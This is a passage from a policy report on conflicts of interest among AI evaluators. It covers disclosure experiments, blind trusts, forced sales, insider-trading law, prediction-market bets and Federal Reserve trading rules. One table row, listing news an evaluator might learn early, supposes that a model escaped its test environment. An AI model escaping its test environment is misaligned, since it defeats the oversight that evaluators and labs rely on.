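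Disclosure can also put pressure on people to follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public to choose between two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes. Each chooser got advice from a stranger who would win something only if the chooser picked the worse lottery. 42% of choosers picked the worse lottery when the adviser kept quiet about this, and 76% did when the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who were told trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about depriving the adviser in front of them of a prize.

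The prizes were small, so choosers gave up little by being polite. But when the researchers more than doubled the stakes, the gap widened to 30% without disclosure versus 75% with it. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when choosers could decide in private.

### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, which the coin and house experiments did not. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, and they advised people who had to guess the number after seeing only a small corner of it. Advisers could accept a payment that rewarded them for high guesses, or refuse it and earn a smaller amount if the guess was accurate. When their pay would stay secret, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose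 it.

Fewer conflicts led to better advice. The average suggestion was 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 too high without it, and the share of people who guessed correctly was 35% with disclosure and 14% without. In a further experiment, advisers chose whether to disclose, and the people they advised were told if an adviser chose not to. Of these advisers, 23% accepted the conflict, compared with 39% of those whose pay stayed secret. In the version where advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired, as it had with the coins.

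Disclosure has also helped when advisers could suffer for giving bad advice. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish their advisers. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found the same when advisers could build a reputation and investors learned how good the advice had been.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to real life. In both experiments, advisers knew that the right answer lay within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was obviously lying. Real experts usually give advice they could defend in good faith. Cain had earlier results of his own to defend, but Church and Kuang had already conceded the main point, that in many real settings nobody can tell whether bad advice came from bias or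 bad luck.

Sah and Feiler (2020) also point out that much of the earlier research equated having a conflict with giving bad advice. In the coin experiment, a reader who distrusted every conflicted adviser would usually have been right. But many experts with a conflict give honest advice, and a reader who discounts it because of a disclosure makes a mistake she would otherwise have avoided.

### How evaluators' reports compare

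This research suggests that disclosure works best when readers know how much to adjust for a conflict, can choose between advisers, and get the information in time to use it, and when the consequences of breaking the rules outweigh the gains. AI evaluators' reports fall short on most of these conditions.

Readers can learn from a disclosure that an evaluator has a motive for bias, but not how much it affected her. Suppose an evaluator who owns a lab's shares puts the chance of a serious failure at 2%. One reader assumes the shares made her halve her estimate and corrects it to 4%. Another assumes a fivefold bias and corrects it to 10%. If she was honest and 2% was right, both readers would have done better without the disclosure.

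Cain expects experienced professionals, such as institutional investors, lawyers and managers in government agencies, to cope with disclosures better than the public. An insurer that reads dozens of safety reports might learn whose estimates are too low. But it would need to know how accurate past estimates were, and serious AI accidents may be too rare to show this. Feedback may not help quickly either. In the last three rounds of the coin experiment, students learned what each jar had held, but the estimators did no better.

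Readers have little choice of evaluator. Only METR has published an assessment of how fast AI is accelerating research inside Anthropic, so readers who distrust METR cannot turn to another team that saw the same evidence. OpenAI has given access to four assessors, but they are studying different things. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that competition for clients can make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. But AI labs usually pick their evaluators, so competition could reward evaluators who please them.

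The best argument for disclosure here is that evaluators can avoid some of their conflicts. An evaluator who knows that a report will list her shares can choose not to buy them, as most of Sah and Loewenstein's advisers declined the conflicted payment. The AEF-1 checklist may therefore do more good before an evaluation than after it. Disclosure won't deter conflicts that are hard to avoid, such as a spouse's job at a lab or an employer's dependence on access.

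Disclosure can come early enough to help readers allow for biased judgement, but it comes too late to address insider trading. METR disclosed an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic in the report the evaluator had worked on, so readers learned of the conflict alongside the findings. But evaluators' reports do not list recent trades. Even if evaluators adopted the STOCK Act's rules, someone who bought shares in a lab's rival the day before a report damaging to that lab could wait more than six weeks to disclose the purchase. A rule for evaluators would need to require disclosure within a day or two, or approval before each trade.

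The penalty should be for hiding an interest, because a biased conclusion is hard to prove, whereas an evaluator's share ownership on a given date can be checked against records. AEF-1 sets no fine for a false answer, but an evaluation group could dismiss anyone who concealed a holding and withdraw or redo the assessment. This would deter people far more than a $200 penalty does.

The experiments also suggest who should make the disclosure. Someone reading a report alone is unlikely to feel much pressure to please its author, but a government official who meets an evaluator every week might, as might colleagues deciding whether to overrule her. They would find it easier to be sceptical if a compliance officer, rather than the evaluator, told them about her shares.

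### Two tests that would help

Congress could test deterrence by randomly giving half of its members two days to report trades and the other half 45 days. Brokers would send every trade directly to the researchers so late or missing reports could not distort the results. If quick disclosure deters insider trading, members with the shorter deadline should trade less or earn lower returns. Researchers would need many years to learn much about congressional leaders, since there are few of them at any time. Evaluation groups could run the same trial with their pooled staff, but they would probably have too few trades to study.

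To test whether disclosure corrects bias, researchers could extend the experiment proposed earlier, in which evaluators judge small AI models with hidden faults and sometimes earn a bonus for declaring models safe. Some evaluators would know that readers will never learn about the bonus, some would know that readers will see it, and some could refuse it beforehand. Staff at regulators and insurers would then read the reports and estimate the chance that each model is faulty. Half would read reports that disclose any bonus, and half would read the same reports without the disclosure.

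Comparing readers of the same report, some told about the bonus and some not, would show whether disclosure helps people correct for bias. Comparing the reports would also show whether evaluators exaggerate more when they know readers have been warned. If accuracy improved only when evaluators could refuse the bonus, disclosure would be a sensible rule for shares that an evaluator can choose not to own, but a poor one for conflicts she cannot avoid.

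## Do blind trusts and forced sales remove the conflict?

Disclosure lets an evaluator keep her shares. A blind trust transfers them to an independent trustee, and a forced sale ends her ownership. But a trust can leave the conflict almost unchanged for years, and an evaluator who has just left a private lab may have nobody to sell to.

### How a US blind trust works

The rules for executive branch officials are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018). An official who wants a *qualified blind trust* must contact the Office of Government Ethics before setting it up. The office must approve the trustee and certify the trust, which must follow the office's model document.

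The trustee of a blind trust must be a bank or investment adviser in which no individual owns more than 10%. Nobody who works there can be a relative or former employee of the person setting up the trust. She may interview possible trustees and say whether she prefers income or growth, but she can't tell them which industries to invest in.

After that, she and the trustee barely communicate, and the office must approve each message about the trust in advance. She can ask for cash or describe her general financial needs. She can also order the trustee to sell all of an asset she put in, if it conflicts with duties she has taken on since. The trustee reports the trust's total value every quarter and its income every year, without naming any holdings.

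But the trustee must tell her promptly when it has sold all of an asset she put in, or when that asset's value falls below $1,000. Until she is told, the asset still counts as hers under 18 U.S.C. 208, the conflict-of-interest statute. If she transfers $2 million of a lab's shares on Monday, she must still step aside from a decision about that lab on Tuesday. According to a 2003 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a trust is blind only to assets the owner doesn't know about. She knows about all of the assets on the first day, so the trust isn't blind then.

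Assets that the trustee buys later don't count toward a conflict of interest, because the person who set up the trust doesn't know what they are. The trust therefore becomes blind gradually, as the trustee replaces the original assets. The regulation doesn't require the trustee to replace any of them.

A *qualified diversified trust* avoids this problem. At the start, it can hold no more than 5% of its money in any one company and 20% in any one sector. It also can't hold companies that are heavily involved in the official's main area of work. The conflict rules exempt its contents from the start. Someone whose wealth is mostly lab stock would have to sell nearly all of that stock before using one.

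### Bill Frist's hospital shares

In 2005 Bill Frist, the majority leader of the US Senate, held shares in HCA, a hospital chain that his father and brother had founded. The shares were in trusts that the Senate Ethics Committee had approved under the Senate's own rules on blind trusts.

Frist said he had no idea what his HCA stock was worth, but documents filed with the Senate showed that his trustees had often told him when they added or sold HCA shares, CBS News reported. Roll Call's *Frist HCA stock sale was proper* (2005) noted that the trustees had to write to him once a trust held less than $1,000 of the stock. He had received no such letter for two of the trusts in his name, so he should have known that he still owned some.

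On June 13, 2005, Frist told the trustees to sell all the HCA shares he, his wife and his children owned. The trustees chose when to sell, and told him on July 1 and July 8 that they had finished, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Frist’s stock sale getting scrutiny*. About a month after his order, HCA warned that its earnings would be disappointing. The share price fell from the year's high of $58.22 on June 22 to $49.90, according to HeraldNet's *Frist stock sale triggers probe*. Anyone who sold $1 million of shares at the high avoided a loss of about $143,000.

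Federal prosecutors and the SEC investigated Frist's sale of HCA stock for 18 months and closed the case in April 2007 without charges, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No charges as Frist stock inquiry ends* (2007). The ABA Journal's *Frist Cleared in Insider Trading Probe* reported that e-mails showed he had begun arranging the sale months before he learned of HCA's troubles. That timing supports his explanation that he sold to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

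Frist's trusts still weren't blind in the usual sense, because he could tell that he owned HCA shares and could order their sale. The Senate committee's sample agreement allowed such an order when a senator's new duties created a conflict. Larry Noble, who ran the watchdog group Center for Responsive Politics, said in an article reposted by Consumer Watchdog that this seemed to defeat the purpose of the trust.

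An evaluator with the same power could order a sale after seeing a bad test result. Her trust agreement could prevent this by requiring her to give the order on the day she creates the trust, before she starts any assessment.

### Mark Carney's trust and screen

Canada bars its ministers and other senior officials from holding assets that government decisions could affect, such as listed shares. They have 120 days after appointment to sell these assets or put them in a blind trust, although officials below ministerial level can sometimes keep up to $60,000 worth.

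Few of the officials subject to the rule use trusts. The Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives an average of 81 active trusts over the past three years, while 1,334 officials were subject to the rule in March 2026. That is about six trusts per 100 officials, and only about ten of the trusts were for ministers or their parliamentary secretaries. Many of the officials without trusts presumably own nothing that the rule covers.

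Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney is the most prominent user of a blind trust. He chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company, until January 2025. At the end of 2024 he held 409,300 Brookfield stock options worth about US$6.8 million, according to Parliament Audit's *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026). When he took office, he put his controlled assets, including Brookfield interests, in the trust.

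The ethics commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, told a parliamentary committee that Carney of course knew what he had handed over and could profit from decisions that raised its value. The two therefore agreed in July 2025 on a *conflict of interest screen*, under which officials keep certain matters away from the prime minister. iNFOnews' *Carney’s ethics filing reveals details of conflict of interest screen on Brookfield* reported that the screen covered Brookfield, the payments company Stripe and companies they control. The published list has 103 names.

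The House of Commons ethics committee's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026) reports that officials had considered 13 cases and applied the screen in six by the time Michael Sabia, Canada's top civil servant, testified in late 2025. In two of the six, the screen had kept the prime minister out of decisions on changes to the tax system. The other four were still pending and therefore secret.

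Critics' main complaints were that the two people who run the screen, Sabia and Carney's chief of staff, both work for Carney, and that the screen lets him deal with matters of general application unless the listed companies have a disproportionate interest in them. Duff Conacher of the campaign group Democracy Watch said that such matters make up 99% of decisions. Sabia replied that the commissioner had been consulted in every case, and that the screen was as rigorous as any he had seen in the private sector.

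In April 2026 the committee recommended that prime ministers sell all such assets within 60 days of taking office, because putting them in a trust "does not constitute true divestment". Its Liberal members dissented, calling this a rule built around one individual. The Liberal vice-chair, Linda Lapointe, said her party would not let the proposal pass, according to Unpublished's *An ethics report just called on Mark Carney to sell his investments*. Von Finckenstein had proposed several changes to the law, but not a forced sale.

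The commissioners disagree about whether a trust is enough. Ontario's integrity commissioner, Cathryn Motherwell, oversees eight ministers with trusts. None of the eight has a screen, because she thinks a trust deals with the conflict by itself. Von Finckenstein's reason for adding a screen seems stronger for a large holding that the owner remembers. While Carney's shares stay in the trust, only the screen keeps him from making decisions that affect them.

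A sale would not have removed every conflict either. In November 2026 Carney asked for another conflict-of-interest screen, this time because of his friendship with the head of Telesat, a satellite company that had won a $2.3 billion government contract in August (Walsh (2026), in *PM Carney asks ethics watchdog to impose conflict-of-interest screen*). He said he had taken no part in awarding it.

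### An evaluator who used to work at a lab

Suppose an engineer leaves a private lab with $2 million of its shares and joins an evaluation group that has adopted the US rules on blind trusts.

| Date | What happens | Does she still have a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | She joins the evaluation group | Yes |
| March 1, 2027 | She puts the shares in a blind trust | Yes, because she knows what is in it |
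| September 15, 2027 | The lab goes public and a 180-day lock-up begins | Yes, and she can now follow the share price daily |
| March 13, 2028 | The lock-up ends and the trustee starts selling | Yes |
| May 31, 2028 | The trustee sells the last shares | Yes, because she thinks she may still own some |
| June 2, 2028 | The trustee tells her they are gone | No, as far as these shares are concerned |

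Her conflict lasts almost 17 months, and the shares are in a blind trust for the last 15. If the lab delayed its listing by a year, the conflict would probably last a year longer. If the trustee kept the shares as a good investment, the conflict might never end.

She could also work out that the trustee hadn't sold. Suppose the trust holds $2 million of her lab shares and $200,000 of government bonds. If the share price doubles and the next quarterly report shows a total of $4.2 million, the trustee must still have all the shares.

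Before the lab goes public, the trustee may be unable to find a buyer for the shares. Private companies often restrict who can buy their shares, and US rules bar assets with such restrictions from a blind trust unless the ethics office approves an exception. The trustee might have to wait for a tender offer, and the lab can decide who takes part. The evaluator's money would then depend on a decision by the company she was supposed to judge.

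An outside buyer might take the shares at a discount of, say, 30%. The trustee would then get $1.4 million for a $2 million holding, which is hard to justify when its job is to look after the beneficiary's money. The trust agreement would have to put ending the conflict ahead of getting the best price.

Andrew Stark, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, suggested a version of this to the Canadian committee. The trustee would have to sell the original assets and reinvest the money, and the official would stay out of any matter involving an asset until it was sold. This would work for an evaluator too, but the trust would add very little, because the evaluator could sell the shares herself and buy an index fund. The trust's remaining advantage is that she can't choose the day of the sale.

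### Forced sales and the tax bill

Selling the shares ends her financial interest in them much more reliably than a trust does, provided that she doesn't buy them back. It also triggers capital gains tax. Suppose she got her shares when they were worth $200,000 and sells them for $2 million. At a tax rate of 20%, she owes

($2,000,000 − $200,000) × 0.20 = $360,000.

The US government lets some of its staff defer the tax on a forced sale through a *certificate of divestiture*. An official who has to sell an asset because of a conflict applies to the Office of Government Ethics before the sale. After selling, she has 60 days to put the money into US government debt or an approved diversified fund, and she pays no tax until she sells that investment.

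The certificate only postpones the tax, because her new investment keeps the old $200,000 cost for tax purposes. But she can invest the $360,000 in the meantime. If the fund grows by 7% a year and she sells after ten years, she ends up with about $3.19 million after tax, compared with $2.91 million without a certificate. The difference of roughly $280,000 is worth about $140,000 today, discounted at the same 7%.

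The certificates exist to help the government attract and keep qualified people, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* limits them to executive branch employees, judicial officers, and their spouses and minor or dependent children. It excludes special government employees, such as David Sacks when he advised the White House on AI. Members of Congress aren't eligible either.

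The Office of Government Ethics' *Individuals Eligible for Certificates of Divestiture* (1995) confirmed that state employees can't get certificates. A California official who enforces the state's AI law would therefore pay the tax at once, as would METR's staff, who work for a private nonprofit. A permanent employee who tests models at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could apply for a certificate. A METR employee could therefore owe $360,000 that year when a Center employee who tested the same model and sold the same shares for the same reason would not.

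Congress could extend the certificates to evaluators whose work the law requires, although it would need to define who qualifies. Until then, an evaluation group could compensate recruits for selling early. The engineer would need about $140,000, the estimated cost of her early sale, plus any tax she owes on the compensation. The group wouldn't need to cover the whole $360,000, because she would have owed tax on her gain whenever she sold.

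### Gifts, relatives, swaps and recusal

An evaluator who can't sell her stake in a lab, or doesn't want to, has several other options, but under some of them she still gains when the lab does well.

| What she does with $2 million of lab shares | Does she still gain if the lab does well? |
|---|---|
| Gives them all to a charity that sells them at once | No |
| Gives them all to a charity that keeps them | Not personally, but a cause she supports does |
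| Pledges half of the shares to charity | Yes, on the other half |
| Pledges $1 million to charity | Yes, on the whole holding |
| Transfers them to her husband or young children | Yes, through the household |
| Transfers them to her brother | Perhaps, if he might help her or give them back |
| Swaps them for a broad fund | Slightly, if the fund owns some of the lab |
| Keeps them and steps aside until she can sell | Yes, but she doesn't judge the lab |

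A completed, binding gift of shares can remove the conflict before the lab goes public, when a sale can't, because a charity may accept shares that nobody is ready to buy. The lab would probably have to approve the transfer. In the United States a charity usually pays no capital gains tax when it sells, so it would get the full $2 million. If she sold the shares herself and donated what was left after tax, the charity would get $1.64 million.

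The gift has to be irrevocable, and it should not go to a charity that funds her employer. Many donors use a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. If the fund kept the lab shares, she would have more to give away whenever their price rose, so the charity should sell them as soon as it legally can, without consulting her.

A promise to give later is much weaker, and its effect depends on whether she pledges a fraction of her shares or a fixed sum. Suppose her shares are worth $2 million and the price falls by 10%. If she has pledged half of her shares, the half she keeps loses $100,000. If she has pledged a fixed $1 million, she still owes the charity the full amount and bears the whole $200,000 loss, so her stake in the lab's share price is as large as if she had pledged nothing.

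Transferring the shares to relatives is the least convincing option. Federal conflict rules count the holdings of an official's spouse and minor children as her own, and Frist's order to sell also covered his wife's and children's shares. A brother falls outside those rules, but he might lend her money or leave her the shares in his will, or she might not want him to lose money.

In a **swap**, a bank could pay her the return on a broad fund in exchange for the return on her lab shares. If the lab made up 8% of the fund, her exposure would drop from $2 million to $160,000, and a 3% fall in the lab's share price would cost her $4,800 instead of $60,000. But lock-up agreements commonly forbid such deals, and few banks would want the risk of a private company's shares. She would also have to arrange the swap before she saw any confidential results, because it gains value when the lab's shares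 do worse than the fund.

The lab could make the exchange itself by giving departing employees fund units worth as much as their shares. An independent valuer would need to set the price, and the lab would have to complete the exchange before the former employee started evaluating the lab. Otherwise the lab could reward a friendly evaluator with a generous valuation.

**Recusal until sale.** She keeps her shares and all her gains, but works on something else until she has sold the shares. A screen is easier to run for her than for Carney, because she has shares in one lab and Brookfield owns about 2,000 companies. But it has the same weakness with general matters. If she helped write a testing standard for every lab, she could make it easier for her old employer to pass, even if she never saw that lab's models. The evaluation group would also have to keep her away from such standards and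 from assessments of the lab's competitors.

### Missing evidence

Motherwell told the Canadian committee that she had seen no evidence that trusts fail, and would want some before forcing ministers to sell. Quebec's ethics commissioner, Ariane Mignolet, was similarly cautious. But a commissioner mostly sees financial statements and complaints, which wouldn't reveal whether a minister had favoured a company because she remembered owning its shares. Von Finckenstein's office published no investigation reports in the year to March 2026, but that is equally weak evidence that trusts work.

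The evidence about sales is slightly better. In Tahoun and van Lent's study of Congress, members who had sold their bank shares voted on the 2008 bailout much like members who had never owned any, as one would expect if selling ended the shares' influence. But these members had chosen to sell, so the finding may not apply to people who are forced to.

When the trustee of an American blind trust reports that it has sold an official's original asset, the notice becomes public. Researchers could use these notices to calculate how long original assets usually stay in blind trusts, and so how long the trusts take to become blind. They could also check whether officials treated a company differently once they knew its shares had been sold. Because the trustee chooses when to sell, a change in an official's behaviour soon after the notice would be hard to attribute to a new opinion of the company.

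## Do trading bans stop the use of inside information?

An evaluator who has sold all her lab shares can still profit from what she learns at work by trading a rival's shares or betting on a model's release date. The law already prohibits much of this, but prosecutors have to prove what she knew and that she owed someone a duty not to use it. If her employer bans such trades, it only has to prove that she made one.

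### What evaluators learn that moves prices

News about one model can move the shares of companies that had no part in building it. On January 27, 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, as investors worried about R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A model's mistakes can also affect its own developer's shares. Alphabet's fell by nearly 8% on one day in February 2023 after its chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement.

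| What an evaluator might learn early | Prices it could move |
|---|---|
| A new model is much more capable than the last one | The lab and its suppliers up; rivals, and companies whose products the model could replace, down |
| A safety finding will delay a release | The lab down, rivals up; bets on the release date |
| A model escaped its test environment, or someone stole a copy | The lab down; perhaps security companies up |

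An insider could be right about a model and still lose money on the trade. DeepSeek's R1 had been public for a week before Nvidia's shares fell sharply, so investors who had already seen its results needed time to decide what they meant. Knowledge of a delayed release is easier to exploit, because the insider knows that the expected release date is wrong.

### The duty owed to the source

US law has no general rule against trading on better information than other people have. The main statute, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, prohibits deception, so the trader must have betrayed someone's trust. In 1997 the Supreme Court applied it to James O'Hagan, a lawyer who made more than $4.3 million by buying shares and options in the food company Pillsbury. His law firm represented a company that planned to take over Pillsbury. O'Hagan had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had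 deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information.

The same reasoning applies to a METR employee who trades on what she learned inside Anthropic. She owes no duty to the seller of the shares, but under an SEC rule, a person who agrees to keep information confidential takes on a duty to its source. She would also be deceiving METR, because her unpublished findings belong to it.

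An independent researcher may not owe anyone such a duty. He might find a dangerous fault in a model that anyone can use, bet against the lab's shares and then publish an accurate report. Professional short sellers lawfully do this with companies they think are frauds. If an evaluation group hires him as a contractor, it needs a written agreement that forbids such trades.

An evaluator can also break the law by tipping, which means passing information to someone else who trades on it. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, she must have gained some personal benefit, and the other person must have known, or should have known, that she was breaking a duty. In 2016 the court confirmed that giving information to a relative who trades counts as a personal benefit. If she tells her brother about a delay so that he can profit, both are liable. Prosecutors would struggle to show a benefit if she mentioned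 the delay while complaining about her week to a flatmate who works at a hedge fund, though her employer could still dismiss her for the leak.

**Private companies.** Section 10(b) covers "any security", according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory*, so it applies to shares in a private lab. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private skin-care company, accusing it of buying back employees' shares cheaply without telling them that outside investors valued the company far more highly. An evaluator who had seen a private lab's next model and bought shares from a former employee would risk a similar lawsuit.

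### Trading in a related company's shares

In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Minutes later he bought options on Incyte, another cancer-drug company of similar size. Incyte's shares rose by about 8% when Medivation announced its sale, and Panuwat made $107,066. The SEC called this insider trading even though he knew nothing confidential about Incyte. Lawyers use the term *shadow trading* for using inside information about one company to trade in another's securities.

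A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. That September, the judge denied him a new trial and ordered him to pay a $321,000 penalty, about three times his profit, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*.

Panuwat's appeal depends largely on Medivation's trading policy, which barred employees from using confidential information to trade in "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and that Incyte was none of these, because Incyte and Medivation made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge read the list as a set of examples.

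The Ninth Circuit heard the case on June 11, 2026. According to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), one judge thought the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing", while another called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy" and read the policy in Panuwat's favour. The second judge also asked whether a written policy would override the general duty that comes with being trusted with information. Akin Gump expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. The case was still pending in August. If Panuwat loses, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

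So it is uncertain whether an evaluator who learns something at Anthropic and buys shares in Google's parent company has broken the law. Her defence might be weaker than Panuwat's, because Anthropic and Google clearly compete. But if she bought shares in a power company that supplies data centres, her lawyers could make the same argument he did.

With one sentence in its policy, an evaluation group could forbid its staff to use confidential information to trade in any security or contract whose price that information might affect, and state that any companies named are only examples. Without that statement, a trader could argue that the policy allows trades in companies it doesn't list.

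A broad trading ban would burden evaluators very little, because they don't trade for a living. Business groups worry that broad duties would discourage legitimate trading, but the coalition brief in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *SEC v. Panuwat* (2025) stresses investment funds, which routinely use what they learn about one company to value another.

### Bets on prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab releases its next model by the end of the year, and it costs 80 cents. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the lab misses the date, costs 20 cents. An evaluator who knows that a fault will delay the model spends $10,000 on the opposite contract. If the price stays at 20 cents while she buys, she gets 50,000 contracts and makes

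50,000 × $1 − $10,000 = $40,000.

If she instead shorted $10,000 of the lab's shares and they fell by 3%, she would make $300. Unlike the short sale, the bet also requires no brokerage account, and a rule that mentions only shares wouldn't cover it.

OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction market bets. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told staff that the person had used confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the bets. Its policy prohibits using confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets.

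There may have been more such trades. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company looked at signs such as the age of an account and the size of its bets. A lucky newcomer could show the same signs, so the count is a reason to investigate but can't be used to estimate how many employees cheated.

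Prosecutors have criminally charged an engineer at Google, which develops frontier models, in a case unrelated to AI safety. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that Michele Spagnuolo looked up confidential company data and used it to bet on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made $1.2 million. One bet was on who would be Google's most-searched person of the year.

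Spagnuolo asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the charges. His lawyers argue that the bets were not *swaps*, the kind of financial contract that US commodities law covers, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They say that if the bets were swaps, a charity raffle would be one too. They also argue that he was a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

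Federal prosecutors face the same argument in the case of a soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026), prosecutors maintain that the contracts are swaps because they "are inherently economic", despite rulings from two appeals courts. ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that on December 1 the soldier was still contesting prosecutors' plan to try him in New York.

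An employer can act before the courts define a swap. OpenAI could dismiss its employee under a company policy whether or not the bets were illegal. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check that their trading policies cover prediction-market contracts. The published rules of METR and Apollo Research don't mention them.

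### The Federal Reserve's trading rules

Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, learn about interest rate decisions before the markets do. In September 2021 the press reported that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made many stock trades worth more than $1 million each in 2020, while the Fed was supporting the economy during the pandemic. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded in real estate investment trusts while publicly warning about risks in commercial real estate. Both left within weeks, though Rosengren cited his health.

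Fed vice chair Richard Clarida resigned in January 2022, two weeks before his term ended. He had moved at least $1 million into stock funds in February 2020, a day before Fed chair Jerome Powell signalled that the central bank might support the economy.

The Fed's inspector general didn't find that any of the three had broken the law, but said Kaplan's and Rosengren's trades had created an appearance of acting on confidential information. The old rules had permitted most of what they did.

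The Fed adopted much stricter rules in February 2022. Senior officials may no longer buy individual stocks or funds that concentrate on one sector, hold individual bonds or cryptocurrencies, sell short or use derivatives. For the investments they may still trade, such as diversified funds, they must:

- give 45 days' notice and get approval;
- go ahead with the trade once they have given notice;
- keep each investment for at least a year;
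- make no trades around policy meetings or during severe market stress.

Making the notice binding matters as much as the wait. Otherwise an official could give notice of a sale every week and cancel it unless she learned something bad. Someone who learns on March 1 of an announcement due on April 1 can't trade on it until April 15, when the news is already public. The wait is less useful against secrets that last for months.

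Some officials have since broken the Fed's rules. In October 2022 Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed, disclosed that managers of his accounts had traded during blackout periods for years. The inspector general counted more than 150 such trades but found no evidence that Bostic had used confidential information. Bostic said he hadn't known about the individual trades.

Adriana Kugler joined the Fed's board in 2023, when the new rules were already in force. She reported in 2024 that her husband had bought shares in Apple and the restaurant chain Cava without her knowledge. She resigned in August 2025, after Powell refused her a waiver to deal with holdings that broke the rules. A later report, published that November, listed more trades in individual stocks, some during blackout periods. She again said her husband had traded without her knowledge. The Fed's ethics official refused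 to certify the report and referred the matter to the inspector general.

The rules didn't prevent Kugler's breaches, but they made them easy to establish. A list of dates and company names was enough, and nobody had to show that she or her husband knew where interest rates were going. Kaplan's trades, by contrast, led to an investigation that took more than two years and ended in a finding about how the trades looked.

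However, the public did not learn of the 2024 trades until late 2025, after Kugler had left. She and Bostic both said that someone else had placed the trades in their cases, and a rule that requires officials to ask permission does not stop a husband or manager from trading without asking. If brokers had sent the Fed a copy of every trade in the household's accounts, its ethics staff could have noticed the trades within days.

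The rules stopped the sort of trading that Kaplan did lawfully. It is harder to know how much misconduct they prevented, because trades that officials were deterred from making on confidential information leave no record, and nobody has compared Fed officials' returns with those of similar people under looser rules.

### SEC employees' well-timed sales

The SEC polices insider trading, and its staff learn about investigations before the public does. In a 2014 working paper, the accounting researchers Shivaram Rajgopal and Roger White examined trades that SEC employees made between August 2009 and December 2011, using records they obtained through a freedom of information request.

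A portfolio that bought whatever SEC staff bought and bet against whatever they sold beat its expected return by about 4% a year for all securities and 8.5% for shares in US companies. The shares that staff bought performed about as expected, and the whole advantage came from shares that fell after staff sold them.

Rajgopal and White found two patterns that suggested SEC staff were trading on inside information. Staff tended to sell a company's shares shortly before the SEC announced enforcement action against it. They also tended to sell after a corporate insider had filed a paper notice of a planned sale with the SEC, but before the notice appeared online.

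The SEC replied that its rules had forced staff to make most of these sales. An employee who owned shares in a company had to sell them before she could join an investigation of it. When the investigation became public, the price fell, which made her required sale look well timed. The agency also said its ethics office had approved the trades in advance.

This is a good explanation of the sales before enforcement actions, but not of the sales that followed paper notices, because those notices didn't require anyone to sell shares. The data didn't identify employees, so Rajgopal and White couldn't distinguish people who joined an investigation from colleagues who had merely heard about it. Their sample also covers less than two and a half years, which is too short to rule out luck.

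Even if the SEC was right about every sale, its rule was badly designed. When an agency tells an employee to sell her shares in a company because it is about to investigate that company, she avoids a loss and the buyer suffers it. She may be honest, but she still benefits from information the buyer doesn't have. An evaluation group would create the same problem if it told an evaluator who owns shares in a lab to sell them before joining an assessment that might embarrass the lab. She should either sell when she is hired, before she sees anything confidential, or keep the shares and stay off the assessment.

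### Bills to stop members of Congress from trading

Several bills would go further than the STOCK Act's reporting rules. They differ mainly in whether members could keep the shares they already own.

| Bill | New purchases | Existing shares | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Insider Trading Act, July version | Banned | Members may keep them, and may sell after 7 to 14 days' public notice | Passed the House 232–198; blocked in the Senate |
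| Stop Insider Trading Act, reintroduced as H.R. 11142 | Banned | Same | Awaiting a House vote |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Banned | Members must sell within 90 days of taking office | No committee hearing |
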